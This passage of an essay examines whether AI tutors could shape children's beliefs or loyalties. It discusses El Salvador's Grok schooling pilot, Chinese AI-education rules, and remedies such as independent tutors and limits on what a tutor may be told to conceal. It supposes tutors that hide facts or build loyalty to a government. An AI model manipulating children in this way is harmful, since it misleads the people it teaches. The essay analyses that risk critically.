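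Officials picked schools with good buildings, internet connections and staff who wanted to take part, rather than choosing at random. Bukele accepts that this affected the results in Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026). The country as a whole scored 366 in reading on the ordinary PISA test, only two points more than in 2022, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026).

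The scores are also weak evidence about Grok, because the pilot began before the agreement with xAI and included teacher training and tools from other companies. PISA tests reading, mathematics and science, so a tutor could have raised or lowered every pupil's loyalty to the government without affecting the scores.

El Salvador's AI programme for schools follows pupils' learning in real time, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). Teachers can use the resulting records to see who is stuck on fractions. Anyone who wanted to find out which of the AI's answers made children trust the president would need similar records.

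### Schools in China

China has many AI companies, but the government sets the direction for all of them. In a 2024 notice on teaching about AI, the education ministry told schools to maintain "the correct direction" and carry out the Party's directives on education (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系* (郭 and 冯, 2026) quotes a rule, in force since March 2026, that forbids AI services from pushing to children any content that might harm their physical or mental health. The rule could protect children from a lot of bad content, though "mental health" is vague enough for officials to interpret broadly.

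Other Chinese rules would hinder a loyalty tutor. Primary pupils may not use open-ended AI generation on their own, and teachers may not let AI replace their main work, according to People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025). The limit on pupils' use would leave an AI little chance to influence a seven-year-old. Under the ministry's framework of November 2026, primary pupils should also be taught that AI can't think, judge or choose for them, and that they shouldn't follow it blindly, according to 粟's *教育部：引导小学生使用人工智能时不盲目听从或依赖其结果* (2026).

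This is good advice, and a government that wanted children to believe whatever a machine told them would be unlikely to give it. But a child can learn to be suspicious of AI without becoming suspicious of the people who write its rules. The framework lists values as one of four parts of AI literacy (中国教育新闻网, *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》*, 2026, which includes the ministry's notice). The ministry wants schools to assess pupils' values along with their knowledge and skills, and local authorities to monitor AI literacy regularly. These values concern AI, so assessing them is far from Shulman's loyalty score. Still, a government that later wanted such a score would already have schools used to assessing values.

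### What it would cost to keep a way out

One remedy is to guarantee every child some time with people her parents haven't chosen. Germany does this by making children go to school, and Hohl asks parents to arrange it themselves. This mainly burdens small communities that live apart because they think God wants them to. The contact might also achieve little, because a tutor could tell Nora beforehand what the outsiders would say and go over it with her that evening. To prevent that, the law would have to keep the tutor out of some of her conversations. Her parents couldn't supervise those conversations, and a few would go badly.

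A right to leave interferes less with how parents bring up a young child. At sixteen, say, Nora could claim an income in her own name, a room and a place at a school. In the rich world that Shlegeris imagines, the money would be easy to find. But her parents, her friends and everyone who has known her since she was a baby might stop speaking to her, and no law can make them continue. The right also doesn't help someone who has learned not to want to leave. If the government runs the tutor, leaving means emigrating, and Nora would need another country to take her in.

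Several independent tutors would help a child earlier. Suppose each tutor has a one in ten chance of leaving Nora with some serious mistake about the world. If three tutors fail independently, the chance that all of them leave her with it is one in a thousand. But if the mistake comes from her parents' instructions and they instruct all three, she is no safer than with one. Her parents would have to let her use at least one tutor they don't control, even though it would be very persuasive. Three sets of answers might also confuse a four-year-old, though a twelve-year-old might enjoy finding the tutors' mistakes. This remedy works against a government only if families can use tutors that the government doesn't regulate. For example, tutors from ten Chinese companies may give much the same answer about the Party if they all follow one official standard.

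Legislators could instead limit what anyone may instruct an AI to hide. Parents would decide which subjects the tutor raised, but if Nora asked, it couldn't deny that many good people reject her church's beliefs, that biologists accept evolution, or that her parents had given it instructions. Her father could still ask it to let him be the one to tell her how her grandfather died. Inspectors could check whether tutors followed these rules by posing as a curious child.

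Somebody has to write the list, and a majority that disliked Nora's church could keep adding to it until the tutor was arguing against her parents at home. A short list would be safer, but a girl who has never heard of evolution won't ask about it, so the list would help only children who already knew what to ask.

A government that writes such limits can also exempt itself, so the limits would protect its citizens only where courts could overrule it. Elsewhere, pressure on the government has to come from abroad. Shulman suggests that companies refuse to supply their best models to a government like North Korea's for propaganda. If companies cut off access entirely, pupils would also lose a good mathematics tutor, and the government might still be able to use a model that anyone can download.

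He also wants researchers to study how loyalty-building AIs affect their users and publish the findings, so that rulers don't accidentally make themselves and their successors delusional. This research would cost little, but it would influence only rulers who prefer sensible successors to devoted ones.
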